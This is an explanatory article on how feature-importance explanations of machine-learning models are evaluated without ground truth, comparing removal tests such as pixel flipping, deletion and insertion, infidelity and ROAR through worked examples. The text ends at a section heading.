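# Evaluating feature-importance explanations without ground truth: what removal tests measure and when they support causal claims

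## What feature-importance explanations claim, and why no correct answer is given

A feature-importance explanation describes which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depended on, and how strongly. Developers use these explanations to debug models, regulators see them as a way to audit automated decisions, and scientists search them for clues about the system that produced the data. Nobody has a list of correct explanations to check them against, so researchers test them indirectly. They remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, by overwriting or masking them, and measure how far the model's score or accuracy falls. Researchers disagree about how to run this test and what a fall proves, partly because "important" can refer to several different quantities.

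### Models, inputs and attributions

Suppose a bank uses a model, a function f, to score loan applications. The input x is a single application, and the features x₁, x₂ and so on are its fields, which are income, existing debt, postcode and number of late payments. The output f(x) is a score, such as 0.8, which the bank reads as the chance of repayment. The bank trained the model on past borrowers to predict the target Y, which is whether a borrower actually repaid. The target is an event in the world, though it is easy to confuse with the number the model computes.

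An attribution gives each feature a score, or at least a rank, for its importance to the output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) represents an attribution as a list with one entry per input feature, and sorting the list gives a ranking. For the applicant above, the list might be: late payments −0.25, income +0.15, debt −0.05, postcode +0.02.

Most attributions are comparisons. Describing the contribution of income means comparing the application with one that lacks an income. The program needs a number in every field, so the missing income must be replaced with a value such as zero, the average income, or another applicant's income. Many papers call this replacement value the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on such a choice and means little until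 its user states which one was made.

Four methods recur in the literature:

- The gradient is the rate at which f(x) changes as one feature moves slightly and the others stay put.
- Integrated gradients is the average of that rate along a straight line from the baseline to x, multiplied by the distance the feature travels.
- The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in output when a feature joins the features already present, taken over every order in which the features could arrive.
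- Permutation importance is the rise in the model's error after someone shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a dataset.

The gradient and integrated gradients can give very different numbers even for a model with one input. Sarpong and Commey take f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients credits the feature with the full rise in output from the baseline, about 0.993. The gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034, because the curve is nearly flat there. Both figures are correct, since integrated gradients measures the total change in output and the gradient measures the rate of change at that point.

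The first three methods, in their usual form, are local, meaning that they explain one prediction, such as why this applicant scored 0.8. Permutation importance is global and gives each feature one score for the model over a whole dataset. A feature that hardly matters across the dataset can still decide an unusual case. Analysts often average local scores into a global one, but Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) found in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that no single framework can satisfy all the properties one would want of scores across these different contexts.

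### Why the correct attribution is missing

Ground truth would be a correct attribution known independently of the explanation being tested. A person can check an image classifier's label by looking at the photograph and seeing a dog, but there is no comparable way to check an attribution. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a test that retrains the model after features are removed, explains this lack of ground truth by noting that anyone who knew which features the model relied on would not need to estimate their importance.

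Human annotators cannot supply the correct explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a person who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong would not need them. An annotator who highlights the words that make a film review positive records what would persuade a human reader, but the model may have used something else. The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. Its mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, but human labels reflect assumptions about what the model should have done.

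This does not fully show that the answer is out of reach, because the owner of a neural network can read every weight and run f on any input. For a small enough model, the owner could tabulate every output. But complete knowledge of f does not settle which features were important, as a model with two inputs can show.

### The OR example

Suppose the bank approves a loan (output 1) if the applicant has a steady salary (x₁ = 1) or a guarantor (x₂ = 1), and otherwise refuses it (output 0), so f = x₁ OR x₂. An applicant has both, so x = (1, 1) and f(x) = 1. The baseline is (0, 0), an application with neither. We know exactly how this model works, but how important was the salary?

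If we remove only the salary, the application becomes (0, 1). The guarantor still secures the loan, so the output stays at 1 and the salary's importance is 0. If we instead start from the baseline and add only the salary, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the salary's importance is 1. The Shapley value averages the salary's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The salary raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added after the guarantor, so its Shapley value is 1/2. By symmetry, the guarantor gets the same three values.

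A stricter bank might require both conditions, so that f = x₁ AND x₂. The same applicant still gets the loan, and the figures for the salary are as follows.

| Definition of importance, at x = (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output on removing x₁ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output on adding x₁ alone to the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

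Every entry in the table is exact. The first row shows whether applicants could lose the salary and keep the loan, and the second shows whether the salary would have been enough without the guarantor. The Shapley value divides the credit evenly for both banks, although they would treat a newly unemployed applicant in opposite ways. Sarpong and Commey work through the stricter case, written as the product x₁x₂, and then move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0). This changes the integrated gradients result from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), because the salary is now present in both the input and the baseline and so gets no credit.

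Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one scoring rule, now called the Shapley value, meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes anything scores zero, and the scores combine linearly. This theorem does not single out one correct explanation of f, because it starts from a function that lists the output for every subset of features present, and f alone does not determine that function. For example, someone has to decide what the output is when only the salary is known. One standard choice fills the missing fields with values drawn without regard to the fields present, and another fills them with values that fit those fields. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent.

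The OR model also breaks the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of this kind rely on this assumption, which they decline to endorse. Experimenters can establish some correct answers by planting a feature they know the model relies on, but a full set still requires a definition of importance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) derives its correct answers from a definition based on interventions on the input, and a different definition could produce different answers.

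### Faithfulness and plausibility

Removal tests aim to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Many papers call this "fidelity", and Subhash and colleagues collected a long list of formulas that go by these two names but measure different quantities. This variety is hard to avoid. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

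Plausibility, a different property, is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing it with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst possible outcome, worse than an explanation nobody believes.

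Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The highlights are useful, but because they are chosen at random, they contain no information about which words the model relied on.

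They also argue that it is unreasonable to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so a researcher who looks for an input where the two don't match will always find one. They would rather state degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. That seems right, but a degree of faithfulness still requires a definition of importance, and the OR example shows how much the definitions can differ.

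### Three things an explanation may describe

"Postcode was important" could mean that the model's output depends on the postcode field, that postcode is associated with repayment among borrowers, or that living in a certain place causes people to repay or default. People confuse these readings in practice because, as Harel and colleagues observe, they use importance scores both to explain models and to pick out plausible causal relations in the data.

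Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate the readings by asking when a feature is irrelevant. A feature is irrelevant to the model if changing it never changes the output of f, at any input. This depends only on the function, not on the data. A zero gradient at one point does not establish irrelevance. For example, the OR model can be written for continuous inputs as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Its gradient in x₁ is zero at (1, 1), but the model depends on x₁ elsewhere.

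A feature can be associated with the target Y in two ways. It is marginally irrelevant if knowing it alone does not change the probability of Y, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds nothing once all the other features are known. If a loan application records both annual and monthly salary, monthly salary may predict repayment well by itself, but it adds nothing once annual salary is known. A feature can also be marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. If two people each flip a fair coin and Y records whether the results differ, knowing one result does not change the probability of Y, but the two results together determine it.

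A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values would not change the distribution of Y. Raskutti and colleagues treat all of these as separate scientific questions and warn against benchmarking methods against one another unless they target the same question.

The choice between describing the model and describing the data also affects how methods calculate importance. Suppose the bank's model outputs 1 when annual salary passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. It doesn't use the monthly salary field, which always agrees with the annual one. Half of all applicants pass. For an applicant who passes, the Shapley values of the two fields must add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If a missing field is replaced with values drawn without regard to the other field, annual salary gets 1/2 and monthly salary gets 0. If the replacements must fit the field still present, each gets 1/4, because monthly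 salary alone is enough to determine the output. The first division describes the model, while the second gives half the credit to a field the model doesn't use. The second would mislead a programmer who wants to know how the model works, but it might suit an economist who is interested in the data.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested both kinds of Shapley value on a simulated genetics problem, where the label was the sum of the causal genes plus random noise. The explained model was a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Ranking the genes by the second, data-respecting kind of Shapley value recovered more of the causal genes at every position in the list. The first kind did better when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, than when it was the lasso, so its success at finding causes depended on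 which model the analyst trained. The simulation's designers also knew which genes were causal, which working biologists do not.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The usual vocabulary for causal questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged them in three levels. Association concerns what seeing X indicates about Y, such as how often past borrowers in a given postcode repaid. Intervention concerns what happens to Y if someone sets X, such as how many people would repay if the bank moved them to that postcode. P(Y | do(X = x)) denotes the distribution of Y when something outside the system sets X to x, overriding whatever would normally determine X. A counterfactual concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a borrower who lived elsewhere and defaulted would have repaid if they had lived in that postcode.

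*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that answers at one level do not generally yield answers at the next. A bank could know every association in its records and still not know how moving people to a different postcode would affect repayment, since richer people may choose certain postcodes and repay for reasons unrelated to where they live. Random assignment is the standard exception. Raskutti and colleagues state that if chance alone decides each person's value of X, then X is unassociated with Y exactly when it has no effect on Y. This exception does not cover the bank's records, because postcodes are not assigned at random.

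Any claim about intervening on a feature also has to specify whether the intervention changes the variable in the world or the input to the model. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses separate symbols for the two, even though they normally take the same value. A clerk who edits the postcode field changes the input but not where the applicant lives. Suppose the model also has an education field but gives it no weight. Editing that field never changes the score, but earning a degree may increase the applicant's income, and the income field then raises the score.

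## The view that removing features from the trained model is the right test

An attribution that ranks income first on a loan application implies that removing income should change the bank's score more than removing the postcode. Anyone who can run the model can check this. In a fixed-model test, the researcher leaves the trained model unchanged, removes features in the order the attribution gives, and records the output after each removal.

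One argument for removing features from the trained model is that this is the model that needs explaining. An applicant who asks why a model refused her needs evidence about that model. A second model, trained without the income field, may have learned to use other fields instead. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) deliberately used classifiers supplied by other researchers and did not modify them.

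The test also needs no human labels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, imagine a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. Comparing attributions with an annotator's box around the car would penalise one that correctly highlighted the road, whereas removing the road's pixels would show that the classifier relies on them.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) treats the fall in the model's output as a proxy for a feature's true influence. A defender of fixed-model tests can go further and argue that if "important" means that removing the feature lowers the output, as in the first row of the OR table, then the measured fall is the importance itself for that replacement value.

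### Pixel flipping and the area over the curve

The procedure known as pixel flipping began with black-and-white images, where removing a pixel meant flipping its value. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. Their attributions are heat maps, which give every location in an image a relevance score, and the test runs as follows:

1. Sort the regions of the image from most to least relevant.
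2. Overwrite the top region with random values, run the altered image through the classifier and record the score.
3. Overwrite the next region as well, leaving the earlier ones overwritten, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the falls in score over all the steps, and then over all the images.

Writing x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k removals, the result for one image is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

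AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

A larger AOPC is better, because a good ranking makes the score fall early and every later step then counts the early fall again.

Suppose a model with four features has the score f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing a feature sets it to 0. Removing the features in the correct order, x₁ first, gives scores of 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. The drops from the starting score are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the AOPC is 30/5 = 6. The reverse order gives scores of 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0, and an AOPC of 20/5 = 4. A random order has an average AOPC of 5, and a score of 6 is hard to interpret without that baseline.

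Both orders end at 0 once all the features have been removed. Stopping early separates them more sharply. After two removals, the correct order has an AOPC of 11/3 (about 3.7) and the reverse order has 4/3 (about 1.3). Samek and colleagues stopped early for a related reason: they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues plot the remaining score and take the area under the curve. For deletion, they set pixels to zero in batches, in decreasing order of importance, until the image is blank. After each batch, they record the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. A low area indicates a good explanation. In the four-feature example, the average remaining score for the correct order is 4, which equals the starting score of 10 minus the AOPC of 6.

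Insertion works in the other direction. The researcher starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. A larger area under the curve is better. If the example starts from all zeros, restoring the features in the correct order gives 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, an average of 6.

The two curves carry the same information for this additive model, but they may not for others. One example is the earlier bank that lends to anyone with a salary or a guarantor. For an applicant who has both, deletion gives 1, 1, 0 and insertion gives 0, 1, 1 whichever feature is ranked first, so both possible rankings score poorly on deletion and well on insertion. The pattern reverses for the bank that requires both conditions. Because scores depend on the model as well as the attribution, a researcher can tell which attribution is better only by comparing them on the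 same model and inputs.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the different starting points for practical reasons. They found that restoring pixels to a plain background can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch a balloon. They avoided blur in the deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for preferring deletion to insertion because deletion's altered images start close to the original, while insertion's start far from it. It also observes that spread-out heat maps tend to do better on insertion.

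### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, a set of words picked out as the evidence for a prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, proposed two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class, r the rationale, and x∖r the text with the rationale deleted. Then:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r), where higher is better;
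- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r), where lower is better, because the rationale alone should support almost the same prediction.

In the four-feature example, using the score in place of a probability, the rationale {x₁, x₂} has a comprehensiveness of 10 − 3 = 7 and a sufficiency of 10 − 7 = 3. For the bank that accepts either a salary or a guarantor, the rationale "salary" scores 0 on both measures, as the first two rows of the OR table imply.

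Many attribution methods score every word without selecting a set. DeYoung and colleagues turn the scores into a rationale by taking the top k words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. To depend less on a single cut-off, they also remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results, as in AOPC.

Their results show why testing without labels can be an advantage. In one dataset, doctors had marked the supporting evidence in reports of clinical trials. The model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its internal summary of the text, matched the doctors' marks far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect agreement). But deleting the words with the highest attention barely changed the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention, about the same as for a random order,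 and 0.046 for gradients. The gap is small in absolute terms because that model classified poorly. On film reviews, where the classifier was good, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text, and 0.058 for a random order.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

All the measures so far use only the order of the features, or a set cut from it. An attribution usually also gives sizes, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test those. They draw a random perturbation I, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature, and compare the fall that the attribution φ predicts with the fall that occurs:

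infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I·φ is the sum of each amount times that feature's attribution, and E is the average over draws of I. A lower score is better. The formula treats φ as a rate per unit of the feature, so a researcher must rescale an attribution that lists total contributions. All four features in the example equal 1, so the rates and total contributions are the same there.

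Suppose each draw removes one feature, chosen at random. The attribution (4, 3, 2, 1) predicts every fall exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Doubling it to (8, 6, 4, 2) produces errors of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for an infidelity of 30/4 = 7.5. The reversed attribution (1, 2, 3, 4) has errors of 3, 1, 1 and 3, for an infidelity of 20/4 = 5. The reversed attribution therefore scores better than the doubled one, even though the doubled one ranks the features correctly and is wrong only in scale.

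Infidelity cannot always reach zero. If the draws at the salary-or-guarantor bank remove the salary, the guarantor or both, each with probability 1/3, the model's output falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. The best attribution is (1/3, 1/3), and its infidelity is still 1/9, because matching the first two falls would require contributions of 0 and 0, which cannot add up to 1.

Faithfulness correlation compares the same two quantities but ignores their scale. Researchers usually credit the measure to Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, and Yeh and colleagues describe an earlier version. The researcher draws many subsets S of the features and computes

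correlation over S of [Σ φᵢ for i in S] with [f(x) − f(x with S removed)]

The value lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. The table shows every measure for the example. Infidelity is computed with single removals and the correlation with pairs of features.

| Measure | (4, 3, 2, 1) | (8, 6, 4, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC (higher is better) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Deletion, mean remaining score (lower) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
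| Insertion, mean score (higher) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two (higher) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Sufficiency of the top two (lower) | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Infidelity (lower) | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

### Probability, logit or accuracy

Researchers apply these formulas to different outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues, DeYoung and colleagues, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola record the probability of the predicted class. Samek and colleagues use a non-negative score for the classifier's certainty that an object is present. Yeh and colleagues leave f general. Sarpong and Commey take f to be the logit, the raw number a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. Others record accuracy, including *TimeREISE* (2022), which explains time-series classifiers, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021).

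The choice affects the result. If the four-feature score s is treated as a logit, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and removing features in the correct order gives probabilities of 0.99995, 0.998, 0.953, 0.731 and 0.5. Removing x₁, the largest contributor, lowers the probability by about 0.002, while removing x₄ at the end lowers it by 0.231. The correct order still produces a larger mean fall than the reverse order (0.164 against 0.104), but most of the measured fall now comes from the last steps.

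Accuracy is an even coarser measure. If the model outputs "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 1/2, its decision on this input stays the same until the last feature is removed, in either order, so both rankings get the same result. Over a large dataset, inputs near the decision boundary would reveal some of the difference. Measuring accuracy also requires the true labels. Removing a feature that had pushed the model toward a wrong prediction lowers the probability of the predicted class, which counts in the attribution's favour, but it may raise accuracy.

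### The comparison of 2015

Samek and colleagues believed they were the first to ask how to judge heat maps objectively, and their experiment became the pattern for later ones. They compared three methods with a random order:

- Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient at each pixel.
- Deconvolution runs the network's activations backwards into an image.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs so that the total stays the same.

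The tests used 5,040 images from each of the photograph collections SUN397, ILSVRC2012 (part of ImageNet) and MIT Places. Each removal replaced a 9 × 9 pixel square, or 0.157% of the image, with uniform random values. The first 100 squares covered 15.7% of the image. The researchers repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

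LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the gradient ranking did worse than a random one. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are unreliable on photographs unlike its training data. Removing features can also create unfamiliar images, which is the main argument for retraining.

Sebastian Bach, who co-wrote the paper, had also led the work that introduced LRP. In response to the suspicion of favouritism, he and his co-authors argue that the test assumes only that relevant pixels should rank high, and that this assumption is independent of LRP's rule for preserving the total. That reply is fair for LRP, which does not use altered images, but it would be harder to make for RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with deletion and insertion. RISE masks an image at random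 thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel stays visible. On ResNet50, it beat the gradient-based method Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677).

In a smaller experiment, Samek and colleagues followed one network through its training and found that its AOPC rose along with its classification performance. They saw this as a possible way to assess networks without labels. It also means that an attribution method can look better simply because the network it explains is better.

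### How researchers use the measures now

Researchers now tend to compare explanations using many metrics instead of one. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications on automatic evaluation metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, including pixel flipping, deletion, insertion, sufficiency, infidelity and faithfulness correlation. They compared ranks instead of raw scores, which they consider meaningless on their own, but the metrics often ranked the methods differently.

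*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) expresses many of the fixed-model measures in one form. Each measure needs a set of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for which responses count in the explanation's favour, and a way to combine the results. Retraining tests don't fit this form because they change the model as well as the input. The paper also mentions DeepFaith, a framework that trains an explanation method on ten of these metrics at once.

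### The circularity objection

Once a formula defines faithfulness, someone can build a method to maximise it. The objection is that the method's high score then shows only that the optimisation worked.

Yeh and colleagues had already supplied the mathematics. Minimising infidelity is a least-squares problem, in which one fits the observed falls in output as a weighted sum of the perturbations. When the average of IIᵀ has an inverse, the solution is

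φ* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Familiar attribution methods each score best under a particular kind of perturbation. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which measures the drop in the model's output, is best for setting one feature at a time to zero. The Shapley value is best for a certain weighting of random subsets of features. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method scores best.

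Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to the insertion and deletion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a second network to a frozen image classifier and trains the second network to rank an image's pixels. Each training step keeps the top k pixels, for a random k, and replaces the others with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class the classifier originally predicted. Training used 10,000 ImageNet images, none of which were among the 1,000 used for evaluation.

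The reported measure is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422 and integrated gradients 0.374. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but only fifth on the older VGG16 network, 0.139 behind RISE. Training a method to score well evidently doesn't guarantee that it will do so on new images. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts a ranking without testing it on the image.

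Their defence begins with a condition, which the title also hints at. If the area under these curves is a good measure of faithfulness, then optimising it is the principled way to produce attributions. They add that random values of k and three kinds of replacement make it harder to exploit one setting, and they report further checks:

- On the ConvNeXt classifier, Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients whether the evaluation replaced pixels with noise, zeros or blur.
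- Ra-NEM had to remove 16.8% of the image to change ResNet50's prediction, against 24.2% for RISE.
- Its heat maps changed least when the researchers slightly altered the input.
- Its heat maps had almost no correlation (0.051) with those it produced after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

The first two checks are less independent than they seem, because all three replacements also appear in Ra-NEM's training and the second check is another removal test, which uses zeros as the replacement. Stability under small changes is weak evidence of faithfulness because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a heat map that never changes is perfectly stable. The randomisation result rules out a heat map that ignores the classifier. But Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal activations as input, so scrambling the weights would change its output even if it had only learned to outline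 the main object.

The objection can be overstated, though. If the top-ranked pixels keep the class probability high while everything else is black, that is a fact about the classifier, whatever procedure produced the ranking. But the optimised score cannot support the premise that the curves measure what the classifier relied on in the intact image. Optimisation may even make that premise less likely to hold. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can cause large changes in a model's confidence, and a network trained against masked images could well learn to produce such changes.

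Even a ranking with the best possible insertion and deletion results can mislead. Suppose a bank scores an applicant 1 for having both a salary and a clean repayment record, 0.6 for having a guarantor without both of those, and 0 otherwise. An applicant has all three. Adding the guarantor first gives insertion scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 1, the highest average of any order. This order also has the largest difference between insertion and deletion (0.40, against 0.33 for the next best). Yet withdrawing only the guarantor would leave the applicant's score at 1. The ranking correctly identifies the field that would raise the score most by itself, but it is misleading about which fields this applicant could lose without lowering the score.

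Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the curve finds the best set of features at every size only if each best set contains the smaller best sets. The condition fails in the bank example, because the guarantor is the best single feature but does not belong to the best pair. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is probably unrealistic for many models, but they reply that anyone who publishes a single heat map has already assumed one order of features for all sizes. Without that assumption, they argue, researchers would have to report a different map for each size.

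## The view that the model must be retrained after removal

Every fixed-model test gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the bank removes income from an application by writing zero in the field. No past borrower combined an income of zero with a large mortgage, so training did not determine how the model should score such an application. If the score falls sharply, the drop alone does not show whether income mattered or the altered application was just unlike the training data.

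Hooker and colleagues built their retraining test on the distribution-shift objection. They argue that a grey pixel is uninformative only to a model that has learned in training that grey means nothing. Their main evidence comes from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which labels 76.68% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the average colour, the original model's accuracy fell to about 0.5%. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and about 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original model lost came from the alteration rather than the loss of information.

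### How ROAR works

The test is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a model, then use the attribution method to score every pixel of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction t of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model of the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
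4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average, because chance affects each run.
6. Do all this for t = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

Lower accuracy is better, since it means the attribution found the pixels that mattered. Hooker and colleagues compare each method with two controls that ignore the model. One ranks pixels at random, and the other is a Sobel filter, which marks edges. A method that uses the model's weights should beat both.

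### The artificial data

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on data where they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features and a label y, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

The random numbers z, η and ε are drawn anew for each example, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z. All 16 features contain the shared noise η, which is much larger than the signal.

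They fitted a linear model by least squares and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, so an entirely wrong ranking seemed to score well on the test. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 had been removed (75% of the features), then dropped.

This proves less than it appears to, because the trained model does use the uninformative features to subtract the shared noise they contain. In a three-feature version, let x₁ = 2z + n, x₂ = z + n and x₃ = n, where n is large noise. If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear model is x₁ − x₃, which recovers 2z. Replacing x₃ with its mean of 0 leaves the trained model with 2z + n, which is mostly noise. A retrained model switches to x₁ − x₂ and recovers z. The label can therefore be predicted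 without x₃, as the retraining test indicates, even though the trained model depends on it, as the fixed-model test indicates. The ranking in the 16-feature experiment was the worst possible guide to which features predict the label, but it was much less wrong about which ones the fitted model used.

### The results on photographs

The large experiment tested 18 attribution methods on three photograph collections: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). The three basic methods were the gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. Most of the others were built on these. SmoothGrad averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares each attribution before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions across the copies.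 Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five ResNet-50 models on each, 2,700 in all.

The table gives the accuracy (%) of the retrained models when 90% of the pixels had been removed.

| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
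| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three basic methods did worse than a random ranking here, though guided backpropagation was slightly ahead when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Plain SmoothGrad usually did no better than the method it was applied to, despite requiring more computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than all the others. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, but they left the reason to future work.

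### The retrained model is a different model

ROAR scores an explanation of one model by the accuracy of another, retrained model. In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), one referee objected that the test therefore does not measure faithfulness to the original model. The referee gave the example of handwritten digit images with a decoy patch in the corner. If the original model relies only on the patch, a faithful explanation highlights only the patch. ROAR then deletes the patch, the new model learns to use the digit, and accuracy stays high. The faithful explanation therefore scores badly, and one that wrongly highlighted the digit as well would score better.

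Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls further than it does under random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, they conclude that either those inputs were not useful to the model or the remaining inputs contain the same information.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a clear counterexample to the first half of this reply. It compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs: removing scattered pixels, and removing a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. With 30% of each image removed, retrained models reached 72.7% accuracy after scattered removal and 43.8% after the rectangle. At the largest fraction tested, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. A randomly placed rectangle contains no information about any model, yet it scores much better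 than scattered pixels on this test. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so scattered removal leaves near-copies of the missing pixels, while a rectangle removes those near-copies too.

Sarpong and Commey nevertheless rate retraining tests among the more defensible measures of faithfulness, because they control for distribution shift. The tests do control for it, but they measure how much information about the label the removal destroyed, and removing the features that a faithful explanation ranks highest need not destroy the most information.

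### Redundancy and recursive ROAR

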